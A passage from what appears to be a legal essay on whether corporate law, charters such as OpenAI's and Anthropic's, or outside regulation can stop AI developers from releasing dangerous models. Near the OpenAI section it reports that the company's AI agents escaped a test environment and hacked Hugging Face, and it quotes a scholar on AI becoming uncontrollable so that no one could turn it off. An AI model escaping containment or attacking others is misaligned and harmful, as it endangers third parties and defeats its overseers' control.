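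In *McRitchie*, the plaintiff counted harm to outsiders only when it lowered the value of stockholders' portfolios. Hart and Zingales count it because shareholders care about it. In their model, a company chooses between a clean action and a dirty one that earns more but does damage *d* to other people. Each shareholder gives that damage a weight λ, from 0 if she doesn't care about it to 1 if she cares about it as much as about profit. She votes for the clean action if

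λ > (dirty profit − clean profit) / *d*

Suppose that delaying the model in the epidemic example would cost the company $100 million and remove a 0.5% chance of a million deaths. At $10 million a life, roughly the value American agencies use when they assess regulations, the expected damage is $50 billion. A shareholder would vote to delay if her λ were above 0.2%. Nearly any shareholder with a conscience would therefore vote to delay if she believed the safety staff's estimate.

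However, shareholders rarely get to vote on such questions. Hart and Zingales assume people feel responsible only for outcomes they decide, and will happily own shares in a dirty company if someone else chose its policy. A bidder can therefore offer a high price for a clean company, planning to make it dirty. Each small shareholder knows her shares won't determine the result, so she sells. Boards that fear such a bid may adopt the dirty policy first. Hart and Zingales call this process "amoral drift", and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, takes its title from their term.

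*The New Corporate Governance* (2022) proposes one solution, which is to let shareholders vote on company policy. It followed a sharp rise in shareholder campaigns on environmental and social issues, some of which might have reduced market value. But directors would still owe their duty to shareholders, and the people in danger could neither vote nor sue. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so only the weight he gives to other people's welfare would matter. Delaware judges would also have to abandon the firm-specific model, under which directors owe duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company.

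### Proposals for banks

The 2008 financial crisis led to more detailed proposals, because the failure of a large bank hurts people who have never dealt with it. Armour and Gordon (2014), in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value*, argued that damages suits do nothing to make banks pay for this harm. Someone who loses a job in a recession generally can't sue a bank for a purely financial loss, and a failed bank could not pay anyway. They thought regulation was unreliable too, because lobbying for weaker rules may be the cheapest way to raise a bank's share price. (Jeffrey Gordon is the Columbia professor who later agreed with the result in *McRitchie*.)

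Supporters of a duty to the public wanted to revive an old rule. In 1880 New York's highest court held directors of a savings bank liable for negligence, reasoning that what would be slight neglect at a turnpike company might be gross neglect at a bank that held poor people's savings. This kind of liability faded after federal deposit insurance began in 1933.

In *Misalignment*, Schwarcz (2016) proposed a "public governance duty" that directors would owe to the public, and drafted a statute to create it. Both would cover only financial companies large enough to damage the whole economy.

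| | Armour and Gordon | Schwarcz |
|---|---|---|
| Who is owed the duty | The company | The public |
| What counts as a breach | Negligent oversight of risks that could threaten the company's stability | Taking a risk that could make the company fail without first weighing the harm to the public |
| Who may sue | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | A government agency, or a private person suing in its name for a share of the money |
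| Remedy | Damages based on a director's earnings; executives and controlling shareholders give up their gains from the risk | Up to $250,000 from each director for each decision |
| Limit on insurance | Directors must bear a loss tied to their earnings | Directors must pay at least 10% themselves |

Armour and Gordon had a practical reason to leave the suits to shareholders. Bad risk management at a bank causes ordinary losses far more often than it causes a collapse. JPMorgan Chase, for example, lost about $6 billion on its "London Whale" trades and survived. Shareholders could sue over such losses, and the threat of suits would make boards more careful before a collapse. Regulators had done little to punish individuals. After the failures of large British banks, only one executive, Peter Cummings of HBOS, faced enforcement proceedings. His fine was about $750,000, and he had earned about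 $3.7 million in a single year.

No director could pay for the damage from a financial crisis, but Armour and Gordon show that a modest penalty can still have a large effect, because the director pays the penalty while the company pays for precautions. A director who owns a thousandth of the company and has a 1% chance of having to pay $1 million has an expected loss of $10,000. She would approve up to $10 million of precautions to avoid it, since her share of the cost would also be $10,000, and fear of losing her savings might make her approve more. Armour and Gordon do not claim that this would produce the right amount of caution, and they say they are "far surer" of the problem than of their solution.

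Schwarcz's statute would let directors weigh public harm as they weigh any other cost, or follow a formula. In his example, a project has an 80% chance of earning investors $50 million and a 20% chance of losing them $20 million, so its expected value to them is $36 million. If the project fails, there is a 10% chance that the company will fail too and cost the public $500 million. The expected public cost is 20% × 10% × $500 million, or $10 million. The directors may go ahead because the expected benefit to investors is considerably larger. If the company's failure would instead cost the public $1.5 billion, the expected public cost would be $30 million, and the margin might be too small. Regulators would estimate the cost of a failure, since they know more about it than the board.

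The release in the epidemic example would fail this test, because even a profit of $2 billion would be far smaller than an expected loss of $50 billion. But the directors might still escape liability. Schwarcz's duty applies only when a risk could make the company fail, and an AI developer could contribute to an epidemic and remain profitable. Even if the duty covered this case, the directors could choose to weigh the harm in their usual way, and the draft statute protects a director who used "slight care". Reading the safety report and questioning the staff would almost certainly meet that standard. A director who was found liable might pay only $25,000 of her own money.

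Armour and Gordon's proposal would work poorly for AI for a different reason. A developer whose model nearly helps someone start an epidemic may lose no money, so its shareholders would have nothing to sue over until an epidemic happened.

Congress has adopted a limited version of Armour and Gordon's idea. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, negligent executives and directors can lose up to two years' pay if their systemically important financial company fails and the government takes it over. They warn that a government afraid of a panic may bail the company out instead of taking it over. Logue et al. (2026) propose sanctions for negligent bankers, consider "constructive" as well as actual bank failures, and oppose creating new crimes just to send bankers to prison.

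### Duties written for AI companies

Harrison Carter (2026) would build the duty into the structure of the company. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a note in the Brooklyn Law Review, he argues that existing forms of company cannot balance public safety with AI developers' need for enormous amounts of capital, and that voluntary arrangements such as Anthropic's are too weak. He proposes that Delaware create a new classification, the "Artificial Intelligence Corporation", with one board to manage the company and another to oversee its technology. The company's AI systems would have to pass "development gates", and its safety obligations would be statutory and enforceable.

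Carter's model is the German two-board system. In a large German company, the management board runs the business, and the supervisory board appoints, monitors and can dismiss the management board's members. Nobody can sit on both boards, and some major decisions need the supervisory board's consent. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers elect half the supervisory board, but the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, can break a tie. Supervisory board members owe their duties to the company, and the public elects none of them.

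If release were one of Carter's gates, the managers in the epidemic example would need approval from people who were not responsible for sales. This could do more for the public than a duty to weigh the danger, because the oversight board could stop the release. Much would depend on who chose the board's members. If stockholders could replace them after an unpopular decision, they would have much the same incentives as ordinary directors.

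A second board can also fail because it doesn't know what the managers are doing. Volkswagen's supervisory board included workers' representatives and politicians from Lower Saxony, a German state that held a fifth of the votes. Yet the company fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that could cheat emissions tests. Carter's technical experts would probably ask better questions about an AI model than politicians would about an engine, but they would still need honest test results.

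This proposal has the same enforcement problem as the others. If the statute required the oversight board's consent and directors knowingly ignored that requirement, a stockholder could sue them on the company's behalf under the *Massey* rule. For the public to have a remedy, the statute would have to give victims a claim or authorize an official to act. Delaware's attorney general can already ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of a company that abuses its powers. But revoking a leading AI developer's charter would be so drastic that directors might not take the threat seriously, and a power to block a single release would be more credible.

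Developers could also avoid the new rules by leaving Delaware, as SpaceX did for other reasons. Armour and Gordon, like Schwarcz, expected banks to avoid any state that imposed a stricter duty, so all three suggested federal law. Armour and Gordon added that the threat of federal action might persuade Delaware to act first, because the state does not want to lose control of corporate law.

Carter's proposal is easy to confuse with a Delaware committee's proposal, made in the summer of 2026, for an "Artificial Intelligence Company", also shortened to AIC. This would be a legal entity for businesses run by AI agents. A supporter argued in a Fortune commentary (2026) that it would give the law "a defined target" for responsibility and damages. But the Delaware bill would temporarily relax state regulation so that companies could experiment, while Carter wants to add restrictions.

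Other recent proposals would improve boards' work without creating a duty to the public. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Corporate Governance Paradigm for the AI Revolution* (2025) calls for companies to disclose their AI use and safeguards, and to accept internal audits and external oversight. Mahmud, in *From Liability Exposure to Accountable Control*, would require a particular governance structure, mainly so that directors can show they have met their existing duties. Either might give an injured person better evidence, but neither would let her sue the directors for failing to protect her.

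### Whether directors would use the power

The best-known critics of stakeholder duties are the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), they argue that directors and executives have little reason to help outsiders at shareholders' expense, because shareholders elect the board and executives' pay depends heavily on the share price. They argue that directors would instead use the new duty to avoid accountability to shareholders, a problem that supporters of the firm-specific model also raise. They add that legislators might be less willing to pass effective laws to protect people if they believed companies were already protecting them.

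The two professors and Kobi Kastiel later studied more than a hundred sales of companies to private-equity firms in states with constituency statutes. The directors bargained for higher prices for shareholders and often for benefits for executives, but they obtained very little for employees or local communities, although the law allowed them to consider both.

In a 2021 response, William Savitt and Aneil Kovvali defend directors' freedom to balance different interests because it lets a company protect people whom a board focused on shareholders might sacrifice. The private-equity study is strong evidence against statutes that only permit directors to consider other interests, but weaker evidence against a real duty. None of the directors in the study risked a penalty for ignoring employees, and many were about to leave a company whose shareholders wanted the highest price. A duty with a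 credible plaintiff and a serious penalty would change those incentives. Schwarcz's draft provides the plaintiff, but its penalty is probably too small.

Bebchuk and Tallarita's criticism also applies when executives cite caution as a reason for delay. Hart and Zingales concede that executives could disguise self-interest as ethics, because ethical concerns are hard to measure. An executive whose model was late because of bad management could claim to have delayed it to protect the public.

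*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* raises the problem, more specific to AI, that some of a company's stakeholders want profit as much as its shareholders do. OpenAI and Anthropic gave their boards unusual freedom to consider people other than investors. But both companies depend on employees with scarce skills and on large technology companies for computing power, and many of these "superstakeholders" also have a stake in future profits. If directors had to balance the interests of everyone the company affects, employees with valuable equity could cite that duty as a reason to release a model. They could not make that argument under a narrower duty to avoid contributing to mass death.

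### The conflict between two duties

Even if a law overcame these problems and gave directors a real duty to the public, they would still owe one to stockholders. The fullest debate about serving both grew out of a privacy proposal. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, had argued that companies such as Facebook should be "information fiduciaries" that owe duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty to the people whose data they hold, much as doctors and lawyers do to their patients and clients. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that the directors of a Delaware company already owe loyalty to its stockholders, and cannot also be loyal to users if the company makes its money by exploiting their data. Khan and Pozen feared that the duty to users would end up too weak to threaten the business.

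Balkin answered that directors have only ever served stockholders within the limits of other laws. If a statute requires a company to be loyal to its users, obeying it is no more a betrayal of the stockholders than obeying a pollution law. The *Massey* rule strongly supports this argument.

This answer works well when the law puts the duty on the company and says what the company must do. It works less well when the law tells directors to weigh the public against stockholders without saying which comes first, because a director who approved the epidemic release and one who opposed it could then both say they had obeyed. Federal and state law may also conflict. Schwarcz notes that members of a bank's risk committee who put the public ahead of investors might be breaching their state-law duties. He thinks a federal duty would override the state one, so Congress could solve that problem by making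 its intention clear.

### Two directors and a rival

Suppose a law required directors to choose whatever they honestly believed would cause the least harm to humanity. An AI developer has a new model ready. Its staff think releasing it now carries a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that would kill a million people, and that six more months of work would reduce the chance to 0.1%. But a less careful rival is building a similar model, and the staff put the risk from the rival's model at 2%. For simplicity, assume that only the first model released creates any danger.

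Two directors, Alvarez and Brandt, accept all these figures. They disagree only about whether the rival would release first if their company waited.

| | Alvarez | Brandt |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival releases first | 10% | 50% |
| Risk of catastrophe if the company releases now | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe if the company delays | 0.29% | 1.05% |
| Vote | Delay | Release |

Alvarez thinks a delay would save 2,100 lives on average, while Brandt thinks it would lead to 5,500 more deaths. The better choice changes when the rival's chance of releasing first passes about 21%. To decide which director had breached the duty, a judge would have to estimate that chance with less information than either director had. If both directors had been honest and had researched the decision properly, the judge would probably find that neither had breached it.

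Brandt's reading is also the profitable one. If she owns a lot of the company's stock, she may want to release and so have persuaded herself that the rival is close. Under Armour and Gordon's approach, executives with heavy stock-based pay would be treated as having a conflict of interest, and an independent committee would have to review the risk. The committee could demand evidence about the rival's progress and ask whether the two companies could agree to slow down together. Using a committee would remove one reason to distrust the answer, but its members might disagree in the same way.

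Schwarcz's formula would favour Alvarez, because it counts the harm the company's own project might cause but not the harm a competitor might cause instead. Applied to AI, it would be easier for a court to enforce than a general duty to humanity. Brandt could reasonably object that the formula would require the more dangerous choice in this case.

The disagreement would matter less if the rival had to be careful too. If a law reduced the risk from the rival's model to 0.5%, Brandt would put the total risk of a delay at 0.3% and vote with Alvarez, though she still thought the rival had a 50% chance of releasing first. But a duty in Delaware corporate law would not apply to a rival incorporated in Texas or China.

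## The view that a company's charter can protect the public

A company's founders can restrict its directors without waiting for a legislature. They can do this in the charter (or certificate of incorporation), the document that creates a corporation and sets its basic rules. Laster rejected the suit against Meta partly because anyone who wants directors to serve wider interests can write this into the company's charter. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used their charters to commit themselves to benefiting humanity.

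Both companies are Delaware public benefit corporations. This legal form gives directors more freedom to protect the public but hardly obliges them to do so, so most of the protection comes from terms each company has added.

### What the statute requires

Delaware has allowed public benefit corporations (PBCs) since 2013. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's charter to name at least one specific public benefit, which can be almost any good effect on people other than the stockholders. The directors must balance that benefit, the stockholders' financial interests and the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects.

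The people who might die in the epidemic example are among those materially affected, so a PBC's directors would have to take them into account. But the statute does not rank or weight the three interests. One board could treat a 0.5% chance of an epidemic as decisive and another as a minor drawback, and both could claim to have balanced the interests.

The people at risk cannot challenge the result. A PBC's directors owe no duty to people merely because the company's conduct affects them or because they would gain from the public benefit. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%.

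The two thresholds are far apart for a leading AI developer. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by advocates who had campaigned against the company's plans, valued the OpenAI nonprofit's 26% stake at about $130 billion. That implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company and about $10 billion for a 2% stake. If OpenAI listed its shares, a small foundation with $2 million of stock could bring the suit. It would have to buy the stock before the decision it objected to, because a stockholder who sues on a company's behalf must normally have owned shares at the time of the alleged wrong.

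A stockholder who qualifies still has to overcome strong protection for the directors. The law treats a director as having met her duties if her decision was informed and disinterested and was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Owning the company's shares does not give her a conflict of interest unless it would at an ordinary corporation. If she had no conflict, failing to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the exculpation clause, so she would probably pay no damages. A charter can reverse this last rule, so founders who wanted directors to be liable for ignoring the public could add a sentence saying so.

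The board must also report to stockholders at least every two years on how well the company has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them. It does not have to publish the report or let an outsider check it unless the charter or bylaws require this. An AI company could write an accurate report about its research grants and free services for schools without discussing its most dangerous model. Greg Curtis runs the nonprofit that owns most of Patagonia, a clothing company and well-known PBC. He told Latsonas (*The Punctilio of Humanity*, 2026) that the form can turn into greenwashing because it leaves so much to the board's discretion.

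If the developer in the epidemic example were a PBC with no special terms in its charter, the directors who voted to release the model would be about as safe as those of an ordinary corporation. If they had voted to delay, they would be safer than ordinary directors, because they could openly say they were giving up profit to save lives.

But the protection covers only decisions. A board that never asked for safety reports would not have made an informed decision about them, so stockholders could probably still bring an oversight claim like the one against Blue Bell's directors.

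### A student lender's rescue

Judges had said almost nothing about these rules until 29 July 2026, when Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Court of Chancery decided *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, a case unrelated to AI. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) gives the facts.

MPower Financing is a PBC that lends to international students so they can attend American colleges. In early 2025 it was running short of cash, and its loan terms required it to have at least $17 million by the end of January. Two investment funds that already owned 25.5% of its common stock offered new financing. In return, they wanted the option to convert about $109 million that MPower already owed them into shares. The final price was $2.25 a share, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. If the funds converted all the debt, they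 would own about 85% of the company.

A committee of three independent directors looked for better offers and approved the deal in March. It did so without a vote, though holders of more than half the stock had asked for one and the company's own lawyers and chief executive had recommended it. Holders of about 30% of the stock then sued the committee's members for breaching their duties and the funds for helping them do so.

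The stockholders relied on *Revlon*, under which directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best price for its stockholders. Cook held that a PBC's directors cannot pursue only that goal, because the statute requires them to balance it against two others. He left open whether judges should examine such a sale more closely than an everyday business decision, perhaps by asking whether the board's balance was reasonable. He could dismiss the case without deciding this because the statute protected the committee. The stockholders had conceded that the committee's members were disinterested and had not been grossly negligent.

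If an AI developer that is a public benefit corporation were for sale, its directors could now accept a lower bid from a more careful buyer, which *Revlon* forbids at an ordinary corporation. They could also accept the higher bid and say they had balanced the danger against the money. Cook did not have to decide whether MPower's rescue was good for students, because the stockholders had complained only about the search for other financing.

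His reading of the statute makes it very hard to challenge a decision as unreasonable. He treated the "ordinary, sound judgment" test as a ban on corporate waste, which Gibson Dunn describes as a company getting nothing for what it gave. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues interpret him the same way in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. A decision to release a model that earned the company billions would be very unlikely to fail that test, no matter how many people the model endangered.

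The requirement that a decision be informed may be more useful to a stockholder. Cook suggested that a PBC's directors must inform themselves about all three interests, so minutes that never mentioned the people at risk could be damaging evidence. But in Gibson Dunn's summary, a plaintiff may have to show that the board failed to inform itself about all three. If later judges take that literally and require a failure on every one, a stockholder could prove that directors had studied only the profits and still lose.

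The protection can also extend to outsiders. Cook reasoned that once the statute treats the directors as having met their duties, nobody can have helped them breach those duties. A large investor that pressed a PBC to release a dangerous model could make the same argument. If that investor controlled the company, however, a stockholder might still sue it for breaching its own duties.

Cook is a trial judge, and the Delaware Supreme Court could disagree with him. The stockholders also made his task easier by conceding so much and by suing without first asking for the company's records. Lawyers for the next group of stockholders will probably request the minutes before they sue.

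### OpenAI's rule for safety decisions

OpenAI's charter has a much stronger rule than the statute does. The company began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run the business on its own, while the nonprofit kept a minority stake and made charitable grants. State attorneys general supervise charities, so Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware could have sued to stop the plan. In October 2025 they agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted about 20 commitments.

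The most important charter provision limits what directors may consider. According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires the board of its public benefit corporation (PBC) "to consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues, where directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Delaware News (2025) describes the rule in nearly the same words. The PBC shares its mission with the nonprofit, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI filed the certificate on 28 October 2025.

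This reverses the usual order of priorities. If OpenAI's directors were deciding whether to release the model in the epidemic example, the $100 million that a delay would cost stockholders would be legally irrelevant. A director of Alphabet or Meta could vote for the release because of that cost, but an OpenAI director who did so would violate the company's charter.

The rule still leaves room for argument. A director could argue, like Brandt in the earlier example, that OpenAI needs revenue to stay at the frontier and that humanity is better off if OpenAI reaches AGI before a careless competitor. She could do so without mentioning the stockholders. Nobody outside the company can tell exactly which decisions the rule covers. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security". On other matters, including prices and lobbying, directors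 only have to balance the three interests listed in the statute. *Drakes Landing* did not address whether a charter can require a PBC's directors to ignore stockholders on one subject when the statute requires them to balance all three interests.

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has several powers to make the PBC keep to its mission:

- It alone appoints the PBC's directors, through a special class of shares called Class N, and it can remove them.
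- The PBC needs its written approval to change the mission, sell the company or create new shares that vote for directors.
- Its Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the PBC's. He can attend the PBC's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

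The nonprofit's directors owe fiduciary duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries. The attorneys general can sue them for neglecting those duties, for instance if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. No other leading developer has anything as close to the stakeholder duty that scholars have proposed.

The agreement with California gives Bonta's office ways to stay informed. Senior executives must be available to meet with the office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. The nonprofit must give the office 21 days' notice before consenting to a sale of control, a new mission or a reduction in its own Class N rights. The office can hire experts to review these transactions at the nonprofit's expense, but it would have to go to court to block one. The PBC must also publish a report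 on its progress every year, which Delaware law would not otherwise require.

There is some evidence that the safety committee does its job. Kolter testified in a trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain, which published his testimony, notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows which models these were or what the committee was worried about. Two short delays would be much weaker evidence than a decision to withhold a flagship model for a year.

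The nonprofit's independence is more doubtful. Apart from Kolter, everyone on its board also sat on the PBC's board as of September 2026. These directors had to switch between serving the mission alone and balancing it with the stockholders' interests, depending on which board was meeting and what it was discussing. OpenAI had promised that by late October 2026 a second director would serve only the nonprofit, but in September it had not named one. Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the nonprofit had a chief executive or any staff to help oversee the PBC. At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

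The advocates judged OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule. Their main evidence was that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. This is weak evidence about the directors, because a board can care only about humanity and still miss a security problem. Nobody has published the discussions that would show what OpenAI's board was considering.

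### Anthropic's trust

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes Anthropic's charter, which gives the company's purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's directors must balance this purpose against shareholders' interests, whereas OpenAI's must ignore those interests on safety questions. In the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing, made public on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warns investors that it may not resolve conflicts in their favour.

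Anthropic relies more on who chooses the directors. In 2023 it described a new body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, that let it elect one director at first and were to let it elect a majority later. Anthropic said in April 2026 that the Trust's appointees had become a majority of the board. The trustees choose their own successors. Anthropic has announced that the trustees now include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve.

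The founders have their own Class F share, and press accounts differ on which directors each class elects. A board that answers mainly to the trustees could overrule the founders if they wanted to release a model too early. But if the founders can choose enough directors to prevent that, the public depends mostly on the founders' judgment.

Anthropic's Trust is a purpose trust, so its trustees serve a stated goal rather than specific beneficiaries. Under the 2023 design, only the company and groups of stockholders with large, long-held stakes can go to court to enforce it. A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic was never a charity, so there was no conversion to a for-profit company whose terms an attorney general could negotiate.

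| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholders' profits in safety decisions | Directors must ignore them | Directors must balance them with other interests |
| Body that protects the mission | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Main power | Appoints the PBC's directors; its committee can halt a release | Elects directors |
| Financial interest | 26% of the company in October 2025, and a right to more shares | None for the trustees |
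| Who can enforce its duties | Attorneys general | The company and large, long-term stockholders |

As written, OpenAI's arrangement is stronger than Anthropic's. Its rule is clearer, its safety committee can stop a particular model, and public officials can step in if the committee does nothing. Anthropic's trustees can only choose directors and must rely on them to act well.

But the trustees have better incentives than the OpenAI Foundation's directors. A delay that reduced OpenAI's value by 1% would have cost the Foundation about $1.3 billion at the October 2025 valuation. The Foundation will also receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this deadline could make the safety committee favour speed. The directors do not keep the Foundation's money and could spend it on good causes, including safety research, so their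 conflict of interest is less crude than that of a founder who owns shares. But a director who thinks the money will cure diseases may find it just as easy to justify a risky release.

### Who can enforce a mission

Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI tested whether anyone other than an attorney general can hold a company to its mission. Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million. He sued in 2024, claiming that its leaders had accepted his money for a charity and then used it to build a business for private profit.

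Usually the attorney general can sue over how a charity uses its gifts, but donors and the people the charity is supposed to help cannot. Musk argued that his gifts to OpenAI had come with conditions, which created a charitable trust he could enforce. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, of the federal court in Oakland, let the claim go to trial. In May the jury found that he had waited too long to sue, and she accepted its finding. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal.

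The result is discouraging for anyone with a weaker claim than Musk's. He had given OpenAI a large sum, could afford years of litigation, and had kept emails in which the founders discussed why it should be a nonprofit. A family that feared the next model would have had none of these advantages. The public could not have relied on Musk to represent it either, since he owned a competitor. The suit's one public benefit was that Kolter and Taylor testified under oath about how the nonprofit oversees the company.

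OpenAI has also made broader promises in the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from its certificate of incorporation. The Charter states that the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Latsonas doubts that a duty so broad can bind anyone, and he is probably right about the Charter, which no court has treated as law. OpenAI also promises in the Charter that if a safety-conscious project with similar values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The attorneys general required the PBC to adopt the Charter as the principles it uses to carry out its mission. But Not For Private Gain notes that the promise would have to be in the certificate to bind the PBC legally, and it is not. Even if it were binding, the promise would not help with Brandt's problem, because her rival was careless.

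This leaves the attorneys general as the most credible enforcers. Jennings has said of her office that "we are not shy to go into the courtroom", and violations are easier to prove because the agreements contain specific promises as well as a general mission. But the attorneys general also have reasons to be lenient. California's agreement opens with a statement that OpenAI provides thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to the state's economy, and its first commitment is that the company will keep its headquarters there. An attorney general who wanted to stop a release would have to challenge one of the state's most valuable employers on a technical question, probably within days.

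### Owners, employees and suppliers

A charter can give directors the legal power to refuse a profitable release, but it cannot make other people accept that decision. Employees and suppliers with a stake in the profits, whom *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls "superstakeholders", may resist. The chapter's main example is OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board had the legal right to do so, but Microsoft, an investor and supplier, and a workforce that OpenAI could not replace got him reinstated within days.

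The 2025 restructuring did not remove these pressures. Microsoft owned about 27% of the new company, and employees, former employees and other investors owned about 47%, according to Latsonas. OpenAI's certificate also lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Assuming every share carries the same vote, stockholders other than the nonprofit had 74% of the votes and could reach two-thirds without it if about nine-tenths of those votes were cast together. They cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months, and the nonprofit would choose the replacements. But they could still remove a few directors for being too cautious, which would warn the others.

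Anthropic has superstakeholders too, and a stock-market listing would add pressure from public investors. Axios suggested that some of them might pay less for the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. If they do, the company will have to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount, and its directors will have a financial reason to show that the mission does not cost much.

The argument from drift is persuasive about crises in which everyone chooses sides quickly, but less so about routine decisions, where the law can help people who are already arguing for caution. An engineer who wants another month of testing can cite OpenAI's mission-only rule, and an executive cannot properly overrule her by citing a revenue forecast. The employees who want their shares to be valuable may also have joined because they believed in the mission, and some would resign if the company openly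 abandoned it.

Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream company, has faced the same tension for longer. Many people believe that the law forced its directors to sell to the consumer-goods company Unilever in 2000 because Unilever offered the most money. The story helped win support for benefit corporations, though the law professors Antony Page and Robert Katz argued in 2012 that the directors could have refused. *Drakes Landing* would now give a PBC's directors a much clearer answer to a buyer who said they had to sell.

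The events after the sale are a better warning for AI companies. Unilever agreed that Ben & Jerry's would keep an independent board to protect its social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. Unilever responded by selling the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling the ice cream there. The independent board sued, settled, and sued again in 2024, alleging that Unilever had stopped it from speaking about the war in Gaza. Jerry Greenfield, one of the founders, resigned in 2025, saying that the company had lost its independence.

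A board with its own mission can draw the owner into expensive disputes like these, which is a risk for investors. The owner usually wins them, however, so such a board may not protect the public. Unilever controlled the money, the factories and the executives, so it could get around the independent Ben & Jerry's board without abolishing it. An AI company's managers could similarly weaken a safety committee by giving it little staff or telling it about a problem too late. OpenAI's committee can halt a release, a power the Ben & Jerry's board lacked, but it can use that power only if it knows what the company is about to do.

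A company can also drop its public purpose. Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation. The company had given up that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. xAI did not announce the change, which became widely known only in August 2025, when CNBC reported on the state's records.

In 2020, Delaware made it easier for a PBC to become an ordinary corporation by repealing a rule that a supermajority of its stockholders had to approve the change. At a PBC with no further safeguards, a founder who controls most of the votes can now make the change almost alone. OpenAI's leaders could not do so as quietly as Musk did, because the nonprofit would have to approve any change to the mission in the PBC's charter and notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to it.

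## The view that protection must come from outside the company

A charter binds only one company, and only while the people who control the company keep it in force. Some scholars therefore think that public authorities have to protect people from an AI catastrophe. Roberto Tallarita, who with Lucian Bebchuk criticized stakeholder duties, made this argument in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*. The Harvard Business Review published the article in December 2023, two weeks after OpenAI reinstated Sam Altman.

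Tallarita saw Altman's return as evidence that a company's structure cannot hold back the profit motive for long. The nonprofit board controlled OpenAI on paper, but Microsoft could hire Altman and his team. Tallarita thought this would have amounted to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders, according to law professor Matteo Gatti's review of the article for Jotwell. Even a charter that ruled out the pursuit of profit would not help much, because investors would put their money into companies with looser rules. Tallarita wrote, in a passage that Board Agenda quotes, that someone could perhaps design a structure that resists "amoral drift", but that nobody had done so yet.

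Tallarita also drew on the economic theory of incomplete contracts. No contract can provide for everything, so someone must have the right to decide what it leaves open. In a company this is normally the board, which could use that right to shut down a project that turned out to be dangerous. But he argued that "if the AI becomes uncontrollable", the board would still have the legal right to turn the system off but no way to do so. He called for "extraordinary legal controls" like those on nuclear proliferation and biohazards, and thought good corporate governance could help "in the transitional phase".

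A government could not turn off an uncontrollable system either, so the controls would have to apply before anyone built one. The nuclear comparison is also imperfect, because inspectors can count uranium, but someone who steals an AI model can copy it at almost no cost. Strine (2025), in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, draws a gloomier lesson from nuclear weapons, that nobody can stop AI from advancing. Strine, a former chief justice, still wants strict rules for the companies that develop it, and international ones if possible, since a dangerous system would endanger people in every country.

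Tallarita thought that, in the meantime, AI companies needed directors with "cognitive distance", who see the risks differently from the developers. The board that dismissed Altman may have had too little of it because several members were AI experts, and the businesspeople who replaced them may also have too little. His best hope for private governance was to make safety profitable.

### Why boards are a weak safeguard

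Four weaknesses support Tallarita's conclusion, and they need different remedies.

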